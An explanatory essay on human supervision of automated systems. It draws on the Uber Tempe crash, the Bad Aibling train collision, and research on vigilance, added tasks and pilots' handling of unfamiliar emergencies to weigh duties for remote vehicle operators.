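On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account. The operator's job was supervisory control, although she did it from the driver's seat rather than remotely. She had to watch the road and the automation and take over in an emergency.

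The safety driver in Uber's fatal self-driving car crash was also supposed to record unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, while keeping her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber at first required two safety drivers in every car, but switched to one in October 2017, about five months before the crash.

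With only one person in the car, nobody else could watch the road while that person used the tablet. There was also no colleague to notice if the operator broke safety rules. Uber had encouraged its operators to report colleagues who did so, and an operator is much less likely to watch television with a colleague in the next seat. A company that compared only the workload before and after removing the second operator would overlook this benefit.

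On the night of the crash, the operator's personal phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. About six seconds before the impact, she looked down again for about five seconds. The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and covered about 100 metres in that time. She looked up one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

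The automation had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, partly to give the operator time to take over. If braking could no longer prevent the crash, the system would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

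Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be optimistic. Still, they suggest the distraction was so dangerous partly because Uber had left the operator as almost the only safeguard.

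The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a test at the same place and time of night, a police officer driving the vehicle could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. At its speed on the night of the crash, the car would have taken almost ten seconds to cover that distance. The officer drove at only five miles per hour and knew there would be a pedestrian, which probably made the stand-in easier to spot. But the operator's view was clear for the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

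She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode since her training, had never been reprimanded, and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. Experience like this makes constant watching seem unnecessary, and the investigators described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

Uber banned phone use and said that managers randomly checked video from inside the cars, but it had no records of how often. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and its failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors. They also noted that the pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk and that drugs had probably impaired her judgement.

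### The train controller in Bad Aibling

The controller in the 2016 rail collision near Bad Aibling, Bavaria, worked away from the trains, as a remote operator does. He managed three stations from one panel. *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), the official investigation by Germany's Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, found that his job took up about half his capacity at the time and ruled out overload.

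Two trains were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, the next station along a single-track line. The controller wrongly thought they would pass at Bad Aibling, so he cleared the train in Kolbermoor to leave. He later realised where the trains should pass, but overlooked the clearance he had already given. When he then tried to send the other train out of Bad Aibling, the signalling system correctly kept the signal at red. He assumed the system was faulty and used a substitute signal, which let the driver pass the red one.

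| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 06:09 to 06:40 | The controller plays a game on his phone for about 22 of the 31 minutes |
| Before 06:39, probably soon after 06:29 | He clears the train in Kolbermoor to leave |
| 06:40:47 | He last uses the game |
| About 06:43 | He gives the train in Bad Aibling a substitute signal |
| About 06:45 | He gives it a second substitute signal further along the line, and the other train leaves Kolbermoor on schedule |
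| 06:46:20 | He makes an emergency call, but it does not reach the drivers |
| 06:47:02 | The collision causes a short circuit in the overhead line |

The controller had stopped playing before he gave either substitute signal. A rule requiring him to stop as soon as something seemed wrong might therefore not have prevented the collision. He made his first mistake earlier, probably while dividing his attention between the trains and the game. An expert at his trial also said that an intensive computer game can affect attention for some time afterwards.

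Researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, whom the investigators commissioned, concluded that the game directly contributed to his mistake about where the trains would pass. They think he later looked at the lights showing the clearance in Kolbermoor but did not take in what they meant. The investigators were more cautious. They could not determine whether he would have forgotten the clearance, or given it at all, without the phone.

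Other weaknesses made the mistake harder to discover. On another part of the panel, the track between two stations lit up yellow after he cleared a train to use it, but the track between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor stayed dark. One light near the buttons he was using showed that the line was reserved, but not for which direction. A 1984 railway instruction had called for additional direction controls on lines like this as money allowed, but this line still did not have them.

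His rulebook did not tell him to first find out why a signal would not clear. The rules for handling a supposed fault were also spread over several documents, and some local instructions were wrong or incomplete. This would have made it hard for any controller to look up the right procedure while a train waited.

He realised his mistake before the trains collided, but he chose the wrong type of emergency call, which went to track workers and neighbouring controllers instead of the train drivers. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung concluded that the right call could have prevented the collision. He had never had to make a real emergency call, and the two types were easy to confuse under stress.

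An average can be misleading when deciding whether a supervisor has time for more work. The 50% figure is well below the 70% limit that some studies suggest, but the game took up about 70% of the half-hour before he put it away. If his job also took up half of that time, the two add up to about 120%, so he must sometimes have been trying to do both at once. Spare time helps only if the other activity stays within it, and little in a game prompts the player to stop when a train needs attention.

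### Assigned duties and private distractions

Neither accident is direct evidence of what happens when an employer adds a duty, because both people were using a phone for entertainment against the rules. An employer can choose a duty that staff can interrupt, train them to do it and tell them which task comes first. It can also schedule the duty for quieter periods or give it to someone else when several vehicles need help. An employer has none of these controls over a private distraction, which the person also has a reason to hide. The accidents may therefore make a well-designed duty seem more dangerous than it is.

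But looking away is no safer when it is permitted. After the Tempe crash, the operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. If her account had been true, she could still have missed the pedestrian while doing her assigned work. A manager might not be able to tell from outside which screen she was looking at.

An assigned duty can also be harder to abandon than a game or a television show, because a passenger expects an answer and a manager may expect a complete log. An employer that measures how quickly staff answer calls gives them a reason to stay on the phone when they should be looking at a vehicle. Staff may also feel less need to check the vehicles when they are busy with work their employer assigned.

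Banning phones therefore deals with only part of the problem, and both accidents happened despite such a ban. An employer that adds a duty also needs to check how well staff monitor the system while doing it. The findings of Parasuraman and colleagues suggest testing staff on the duty and the monitoring together, including some failures that come without warning.

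## Can an extra task help when there is too little to do?

People also miss things when watching is their only job. When they watch for rare events over a long period, they detect fewer of them as time goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. An extra task might therefore keep a supervisor alert.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces vigilance research to 1943, when Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British radar operators missed German submarines. In his two-hour laboratory test, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

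Some researchers doubt that the decline matters outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters cause it by imposing a dull watch on people. In one study of mammogram screening, where a miss can have grave consequences, readers did not get worse at spotting signs of cancer. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that people do get worse in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. Those jobs are much closer to remote supervision than reading mammograms is.

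### Two explanations with opposite advice

According to overload theories, watching takes constant effort because people have to tell rare signals from ordinary events, and this uses up their attention faster than they can restore it. According to underload theories, watching is so monotonous that people become drowsy or start thinking about something else.

According to Mishler and Chen's *Boring but Demanding*, more work should make the decline steeper if watching exhausts people, but smaller if it bores them. If exhaustion is the cause, an employer should take duties away.

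Both explanations have support. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people's performance declined more when the watch was harder, and others in which it improved once the watch became more varied or engaging. A compromise is that people do best with a moderate load. In one experiment, performance fell under low and high loads but held steady under a moderate one, although researchers have not always been able to repeat this result.

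Being busy does not by itself prevent the decline. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people watch for targets while doing a driving-like tracking task. Performance declined on some measures even though the session lasted only about 12 minutes. They concluded that overload, underload and motivation all contributed.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

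In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) tested 30 people at MIT on a very dull supervisory job. Each person supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, which held only four hidden targets. The software prompted for a decision on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Three people at a time worked on separate missions in the same room, and they were free to talk, eat, read or use their phones.

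The mission required an average of 1.87% of people's time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were busy for 11.4%, or about 27 minutes, because they kept revising plans and ordering searches that nobody had asked for. These figures exclude time spent just watching. People were busy for about the same total time however often the software prompted them.

Hart used video to classify what people were doing. On average, they were distracted 44% of the time, and their focus on the mission declined until the third hour. The table compares the average with four of the eight best performers.

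| | Focused on the mission | Multitasking with eyes on the screen | Distracted | Busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 30 | 34% | 22% | 44% | 11% |
| First place | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| Second place | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| Third place | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| Sixth place | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |

The winner hardly spoke and rarely looked away from the screen. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political debate with his back to the screen, but he turned round to check it about 42 times an hour. The woman he was debating worked on a laptop project whenever he turned to his mission, and she was not among the best performers. The same conversation distracted both of them, so the difference in their performance probably came from how often they went back to the mission.

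Hart concludes that distraction need not harm performance if people switch back to the main task often enough. That is true of the best performers, but it is a risky basis for staffing, because an employer responsible for passengers has to worry most about the people who did badly. Five of Hart's 30 participants destroyed no hostile targets, while everyone in an earlier experiment with a moderate workload destroyed at least one. More than a third of Hart's participants destroyed every hostile target, which nobody managed in the earlier experiment, but they had only two to destroy instead of five.

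The work that people invented for themselves had mixed results. Busier people found and destroyed targets sooner, although finding targets sooner may partly explain why they were busier, since each target gave them more to do. Their vehicles were worse at tracking, which the software handled best when people watched without interfering. Each extra percentage point of busy time was associated with about 0.6 points less tracking. Busier people also answered questions about the mission less accurately.

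Responses to prompts were a poor guide to how well people were watching. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, a journal article on the experiment, reports that people generally got faster at responding to the software's prompts over the four hours, even as they became less able to stay focused.

Prompting people more often may not suit everyone either. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), people did one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but possibly not those who could stay focused by themselves.

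### Talking to a driver who is losing focus

Hart's experiment can't show whether an assigned task would have helped, because people chose their own distractions. Driving studies have tested this more directly. In *Potential benefits and costs of concurrent task engagement to maintain vigilance*, Atchley and Chan (2011) gave people a word-association task during a monotonous drive in a simulator. People drove better when the task began late in the drive, but not when it lasted the whole drive. Atchley and Chan concluded that a well-timed task can help when vigilance is at its lowest.

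Later studies used longer drives. Chan and Atchley (2011), in *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task when Feeling Fatigued*, again found that a verbal task improved driving when fatigue was greatest. *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness* (2014) reports that recordings of brain activity also showed greater alertness during a 90-minute drive. The drivers in these studies were also steering, which gave them more to do than a supervisor has. In laboratory watches, however, Chan found robust interference between the verbal task and the watch, as reported in *Benefits and Cost of Dual-Tasking in a Vigilance Task*.

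Mishler and Chen's experiment was closer to supervision. They showed 117 students a 45-minute video from a self-driving car. The students had to press a key whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line, which 68 of the 1,350 did. One group had no other task. Another also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The last group answered eight questions about the drive, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

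Students who answered the general questions detected 98.0% of the dangerous vehicles, compared with 94.5% in each of the other groups, so they missed one or two vehicles instead of nearly four. Their detection rate fell early in the drive and then held steady, while the other groups' rates kept falling until the third quarter. Responses slowed by about a tenth of a second in all the groups, and the questions made no reliable difference to this slowing.

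Questions about the drive did not help. Mishler and Chen suggest that the questions stimulated the students but also occupied their visual attention, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. The layout of the video supports this explanation. The signs and objects in the questions were always on the right side of the road, while the danger came from the oncoming lane, so the questions drew the students' eyes away from what they had to watch.

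The experiment could not measure the most serious possible harm, because the researchers never asked a question while a dangerous vehicle was crossing the line. A passenger could call a remote operator at just such a moment. Dangerous vehicles also appeared often, about three every two minutes, so the result may not hold for a supervisor who waits hours for a problem.

### Recent work with automated vehicles

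*Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of conversation in a real automated car on a closed track. Forty people sat through repetitive three-minute laps with nothing to do except stay ready to take over. Near the end, a voice assistant based on a large language model talked to 25 of them for two minutes and asked what they could see around them. Those 25 then rated themselves less sleepy than before, and less sleepy than the 15 who had continued in silence.

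The ratings came about a minute after the conversation ended, so they don't show how long the effect lasted. Some people kept yawning, and some said the assistant made it harder to focus on the road. Cockram and colleagues did not analyse how well people took control of the car afterwards, but they cite earlier simulator research in which drivers with a simple voice assistant were 39% more likely to take over successfully.

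Boredom is a problem on longer drives. In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that people were more fatigued after 50 minutes of automated driving with no other task than while doing an n-back memory task. Four in five showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. But the n-back task also slowed remote assistants in the experiment by Schrank and colleagues, so a task that keeps people awake can still interfere with their decisions.

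Other evidence on taking over is mixed. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports continuing disagreement about the effect of other tasks. More complex tasks generally make drivers slower to take over, but some tasks cause fatigue and others counteract it. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to compare drivers who had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. The type of hazard affected how drivers handled the car more than whether they had another task, or which one.

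These studies are about people who take over a car from its driving seat, and most used simulators. There is less evidence on remote operators. Future Transport News' *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver* reports that the researchers Khastgir and Kim consider research on remote operators' vigilance and workload limited. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, people watching only three cars made unnecessary interventions, which is consistent with underload, but the experiment did not test whether an extra task would have helped.

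### Idle time as a reserve

Employers also have a financial reason to fill idle time. An expert interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that remote operation is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. But idle time may already be helping operators do their main job better.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, had 48 people, working alone or in pairs, direct simulated robots that searched for explosives. In the harder version, each member of a pair controlled at least 35% fewer robots than a person working alone, felt 27% less time pressure and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. Sharing the work clearly left people with spare capacity, but in 20 minutes pairs found only about 30 mines between them, while one person alone found 28. Whetten and colleagues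 think the remaining mines became harder to find, which left pairs with little use for their spare capacity.

They therefore used a simulation to see how spare capacity affects performance. Each robot's performance rises while the operator attends to it and falls afterwards. A fully occupied operator returns to a robot only when its performance has dropped to the lowest acceptable level. An operator with spare time can return sooner, which keeps the robot working well for longer. Total performance was highest when the operator kept half their capacity free, so an operator who could manage ten robots achieved more with five. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% to account for communication.

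This benefit is probably smaller in practice than in the model. With the settings Whetten and colleagues used, a fully occupied operator never brought a robot above a tenth of its best possible performance, so extra attention could improve performance a great deal. The model also leaves out mistakes and the way switching between robots reduces performance. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions.

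The simulated operator also spends the free time on the same robots. If an employer filled that time with passenger calls, the benefit would disappear. The argument is strongest where a supervisor can help by checking in early, for example by redirecting a drone before it reaches a dead end. It is weaker for agents who wait for requests, because they can't help a car until it sends one. Their idle time is useful mainly because it lets them answer the next request immediately.

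### What made added work helpful

The timing of the extra task mattered most. Mishler and Chen note that the tasks that helped in earlier research were mostly brief and occasional, and did not overlap with the events people were watching for. In one study, truck drivers in a simulator drove better with a short voice task every 15 minutes. The tasks that made vigilance worse tended to be continuous and to burden people's memory. People can start to miss more events within the first half hour, so an employer who adds a short task only late in a shift may have waited too long.

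People also have to be able to drop the extra task when something happens. Cockram and colleagues instructed their voice assistant to pause if the driver seemed busy and to stop if it became a distraction. Most real duties are harder to interrupt, and few people return to the screen as reliably as the runner-up in Hart's study did.

A relevant extra task helps if it directs attention to what might go wrong. Mishler and Chen cite an air-traffic experiment in which clicking on each aircraft as it entered the airspace prevented the decline. A remote supervisor could similarly confirm each vehicle's status at intervals. Otherwise, a short spoken task that leaves the eyes free is probably safer than a visual one about something else on the road.

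Useful tasks of this kind involve very little work. Answering eight yes-or-no questions in 45 minutes would not justify removing a member of staff, and handling complaints or writing reports takes much more work than that. Keeping supervisors alert is therefore a weak reason to give them a substantial second duty.

Employers can also keep people alert without adding a duty. Hemmerich and colleagues describe evidence that rest breaks at least partly restore vigilance. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) found that regular performance feedback can reduce the decline in vigilance, although the effect depended on people's cognitive ability. SAFER's *Final Report* on remote operation explores whether systems that detect tired or distracted drivers could also be used for remote operators.

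Some fatigue comes from too little sleep rather than too little to do. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025) followed on-board operators for two months and found that 27% of their shifts came after less than six hours of sleep. Better rotas would help those operators more than an extra task.

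## Does skill on practised routines carry over to unfamiliar situations?

A remote operator who easily handles puddles and parked cars while answering passengers may still struggle when a vehicle encounters something new. Most experiments on additional tasks used problems that people had just practised, so their results apply to new problems only if the skill carries over. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect that skill learned in one task or setting has on performance in another. Evidence from pilots suggests that people transfer practised actions much better than the ability to recognise when those actions are needed.

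### Three levels of performance

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided skilled work into three levels. At the skill level, people act smoothly without thinking about each movement. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a rule they learned for it. At the knowledge level, they have no rule that fits, so they have to reason from their goal and their understanding of how things work.

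A practised remote operator works at the skill level when clicking "Accept" or placing points on a map. Guiding a shuttle around a parked van is rule-level work because the operator follows a known rule, plotting a path around a parked vehicle if it blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear.

For the knowledge level, suppose a shuttle stops at a puddle and its software proposes clearance, as it has many times before, but this time the water is welling up through cracks in the road. The operator has to consider whether the water has washed away the ground underneath, whether the road will hold a loaded shuttle, whether the shuttle can safely back away, and whom to warn. Someone who used to repair water mains might have a rule for this, so the level depends on the person as well as the problem.

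The operator might also never reach the knowledge level. The request looks like every other puddle request, so an operator busy with a call may see the reflections, apply the usual rule and give clearance. Similarly, the two students who took dictation while reading missed patterns in the dictated words.

Employers can't prepare people for unfamiliar situations by writing a rule for every case. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that "if-then" checklists have served aviation well but become brittle as automated aircraft gain more possible states than anyone can list. Pilots then need flexible problem-solving, which drills for particular faults can't teach. Automated vehicles on public streets probably face an even wider range of situations.

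### Why a new problem takes back the attention that practice freed

Practice frees attention because a learned response replaces reasoning. In an unfamiliar situation, the operator has no learned response and has to reason. With the cracked road, the operator must keep several facts in mind, imagine what could happen and compare the options. An operator might plot a path around a van while listening to a passenger, but would probably lose track of either the passenger or the road when deciding how to handle the cracked road. Spare capacity measured on routine requests may therefore be missing in unfamiliar situations, when the operator most needs it.

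Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, measured how well pilots perform a side task when something goes wrong. Twenty-six professional pilots flew a simulated light aircraft while hearing a number every 2.5 seconds. They clicked a button once if the number was odd and twice if it was even, but were told always to put flying first. When an engine failed, the pilots answered 257 milliseconds more slowly than during a normal take-off, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower.

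A jammed wing flap and a sudden shift of cargo each slowed the answers by about 130 milliseconds. In all three of these emergencies, the delay lasted the full 28 seconds the researchers measured. It wore off quickly after a lightning strike or the loss of the main display, neither of which required the pilots to correct the aircraft's path.

Dealing with the problem seems to have taken more of the pilots' attention than being surprised by it, and surprise alone did not explain why they answered more slowly. Pilots rated how surprised they were and how startled, meaning how strongly they reacted to a sudden threat. Answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale, but surprise had no reliable effect once the researchers accounted for startle and for differences between the events.

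This evidence fits the idea that a new problem uses up spare capacity, but doesn't prove it. The engine, flap and cargo emergencies all required more work at the controls, which a remote assistant does not have to do. The pilots also heard numbers in every flight, so the experiment can't show whether the side task made their flying worse. It does show that people who cope well with a side task in normal conditions can do much worse at it within seconds of an emergency starting.

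### What carries over from one task to another

An early theory of transfer holds that practising one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed it in 1901, after finding that people who practised estimating the areas of certain shapes improved much less on shapes of other kinds and sizes. In later versions, the shared elements are rules or steps rather than features.

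A remote operator starts nearly every request the same way, by accepting it, looking at the video, checking the map and choosing an action. Skill at these steps should carry over almost completely to an unfamiliar problem. But judging whether a cracked road is safe has little in common with judging a reflection, so skill at one should help little with the other. A new operator may therefore look fluent on an unfamiliar case and quickly reach a wrong answer.

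Another theory holds that people perform better when their training matches what they have to do later. In 1977 Morris, Bransford and Franks had people judge either the meaning of words or what the words rhymed with. People who had judged meaning were better at recognising the words later, but those who had judged rhymes did better when they were tested on rhymes. If operators always know in training which problem is coming, they practise carrying out a solution but not identifying the problem, which they must do first at work.

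Transfer can also come from understanding a principle. Charles Judd reported in 1908 that boys who had learned how water bends light were at first no better than others at hitting an underwater target with darts, but adapted much better when he changed the depth of the water. A test at the original depth alone would not have shown the benefit of the lesson. Similarly, a test on routine requests may not distinguish an operator who understands the vehicle from one who has memorised the steps.

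The skill of combining two tasks may carry over to new tasks separately from the skill of doing each one. *Transferability of Dual-Task Coordination Skills after Practice with Changing Component Tasks* compared people who had practised a visual and an auditory task together with people who had practised them separately. The signals and correct responses changed repeatedly during practice, so nobody could rely on fixed habits. In a final session with new combinations, people who had practised the tasks together did better, which suggests they had learned a general skill of combining two tasks.

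An employer could reasonably hope that experience of juggling calls and requests will help with new kinds of both, although the people in that experiment were still giving simple responses to sights and sounds. For both Schubert's participants and the two dictation students, changing a well-practised task brought back some of the difficulty. People seem to gain some general coordination skill, but much less than they gain by repeating one particular pair of tasks.

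### The same emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots offer a stricter test of transfer, because they repeatedly rehearse a few emergencies. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to each emergency when it came in the form they knew from training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they had not met before.

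*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that pilots responded more slowly and carried out procedures less correctly when events came as a surprise. The events were an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind close to the ground, and an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift.

The pilots knew the right procedure for each emergency and had just carried it out perfectly, so their difficulty must have come largely from recognising the emergency or from staying composed enough to act. Geven says that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that ordinary drills leave this step out. A problem with no known procedure would presumably be harder still. The study was small, but every pilot in it would have received a perfect score from an airline that tested only the familiar versions.

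Rarity also slows people down. *Identifying Black Swans* (2009), which concerns computer models of pilots' responses, links this to the Hick–Hyman law. In its usual form, the law is

response time = a + b × log₂(1/p),

where p is the probability of the event, and a and b are constants for the person and the task. Each time an event becomes half as likely, the response takes b longer. In an experiment with three equally likely problems, log₂(1/p) is about 1.6. For a problem that makes up one request in 1,000, it is about 10. If b is 150 milliseconds, an illustrative figure, the rare problem adds only about 1.3 seconds. The law assumes that people already know the response, however, so it leaves out the time they need to work out a new one. For a remote assistant, that time matters far more than the extra second.

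Performance figures can depend on a single rehearsed event without this being obvious. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* notes that the performance figures behind the decision to continue or abandon a take-off are based mainly on engine failures. Many other faults can make an aircraft unfit to fly, and a tyre that fails at high speed can produce noises and vibrations that a pilot has never experienced. A remote-assistance company would make the same mistake if it used handling times measured on blocked lanes to plan for every kind of request.

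### Whether varied practice helps

If predictable training is the problem, less predictable training should transfer better. Researchers in the Netherlands tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot made 14 short practice flights with engine or rudder failures, totalling about half an hour. Ten pilots always knew what would fail and repeated similar failures in a row. For the other ten, the type of failure changed every two flights, and its timing and side also varied. When a new type was introduced, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

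All the pilots then took off from a different airport. The right engine slowly lost much of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised managing each kind of fault, but not both together, and they had not practised landing with them. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of those ten lost control in the air.

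The two groups did about equally well, however, in a separate test where the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, a fault unrelated to what they had practised. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven engine power affects an aircraft rather than a general ability to handle surprises. The common-elements theory would predict this result, although with ten pilots in each group, a modest general benefit could have gone unnoticed.

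The pilots also took longer to identify the failures during varied practice, so a training manager who judged the two courses by how smoothly people performed during them would probably choose the predictable one.

The researchers tested the pilots in the same session as the practice, so the advantage might have faded within weeks. Three pilots in the varied group had also temporarily lost roll control while practising, which may have taught them to avoid it. However, the difference in successful landings remained statistically significant without these three pilots.

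Training for remote operators should vary the requests and mix up their order. A course might include puddles that are safe to cross, puddles that hide a kerb, and water coming up through the road, without telling operators which comes next. This should help them judge road surfaces, but it may do little to help them handle a request about a confused passenger or a false police instruction.

### What survives years of supervising automation

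The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including the unusual cases. Because the automation does the ordinary work, people also lose the practice that would have prepared them for those cases. A person may take over only when something is already wrong, and then needs more skill than usual. Simulators help, but they can't be programmed with faults that no one has foreseen. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

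In a test, 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though only two said they at least sometimes practised flying with all the main aids switched off. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles when locating the point where they had to abandon the landing.

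The researchers also disabled the alerts for instrument faults and gave the pilots false readings. When the airspeed readings failed, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but 15 flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar faults.

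Every couple of minutes, except during the instrument faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Following what the automation does may therefore be a kind of practice. If so, giving supervisors another duty during quiet hours could weaken their skills over months, even if no vehicle needs help during those hours. But the correlations come from only 16 people, and pilots who were less skilled to begin with may also have been less interested in the flight.

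The loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in June 2009 illustrates the danger Bainbridge described. The autopilot had flown the routine part of the journey, but it disconnected when the airspeed readings briefly disagreed, probably because of ice. The crew had to take over when the instruments were least reliable. *Startle!* (2017), published by the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, attributes the crash largely to the crew's inability to understand or cope with this temporary fault.

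Air defence crews have faced a related problem. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot batteries successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. But the system misclassified some tracks, which led to an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces. The crews could have helped most by noticing the few cases in which the usually reliable system was wrong.

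Better vehicle software may change remote assistance in the same way. In an invented example, an operator gets 95 routine requests in a shift, which take 20 seconds each, and five difficult ones, which take five minutes each. An update then lets the vehicles handle four-fifths of the routine requests themselves.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per shift | 100 | 24 |
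| Difficult requests | 5 (5%) | 5 (21%) |
| Average time per request | 34 s | 78 s |
| Total time on requests | 57 min | 31 min |

Requests fall by 76%, but the total time they take falls by only 45%. A manager who counted requests would greatly overestimate how much time the update had freed. The operator also has fewer easy cases in which to practise using the controls and learn how the vehicles normally behave, but faces as many difficult cases as before.

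### Evidence that expertise does carry over

Remote assistants may be better prepared for new problems than airline pilots. Pilots often repeat a few standard drills, but an assistant for a large fleet naturally gets varied practice, seeing different streets, weather and road users all day. After thousands of requests, an assistant may have a useful rule for almost anything. According to Hancock and colleagues, the expertise that helps pilots deal with unexpected events also includes judgement, as well as knowledge of a particular field.

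Several results support this view. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, pilots with more flying hours slowed less on the side task (a correlation of about −0.6). Age had almost the same correlation with slowing, so the researchers could not separate the effect of experience from that of other differences between older and younger pilots. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* reports a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. Test pilots deliberately fly aircraft in unusual conditions, which may be why they reacted faster, but employers also select them for unusual ability.

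Training in how to respond to surprise may help too. Flight Safety Foundation describes how a researcher named Gillen gave crews targeted training for the moments after a startling event. Trained crews did equally well in two different scenarios, which Gillen took as a sign that the training applied broadly. He recommended focusing on the first 30 seconds after the event and testing whether the benefit lasts. This is more hopeful than the Dutch result, in which practice with one kind of fault did not clearly help with another. Learning to pause and reassess may help in a wider range of situations than learning about engines does.

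Remote assistants usually have more time as well. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared urgent and less urgent surprises. In a twin-engine simulator, an engine failure made trainees fly much less accurately, while a minor instrument fault had little effect. Trainees in a more familiar single-engine aircraft performed better and were less anxious. The comparison between aircraft is weak because different trainees flew them and the urgent event was a stall in one and an engine failure in the other. The effect of urgency is more convincing because the same trainees faced both kinds of event. It suggests that an assistant can handle a surprise better if the vehicle has already stopped safely.

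These are good reasons to expect experienced assistants to outperform the novices in most experiments, but weaker reasons to give those assistants more duties. Most of the evidence compares how well people handled an emergency with no other job competing for their attention. Chen and colleagues did include a side task, but pilots could neglect it without consequence, whereas an assistant can't so easily neglect a passenger who needs help.

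Varied experience also teaches people only if they find out when they were wrong. A pilot who misjudges an engine failure feels the aircraft roll. A remote assistant who wrongly approves a vehicle's path may, by luck, see it drive on without incident and move to the next request unaware of the mistake. After a thousand approvals without feedback, the assistant may be more confident but no better at spotting unsafe paths. Companies could correct this by reviewing a sample of decisions with the people who made them.

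### From three rehearsed requests to a working shift

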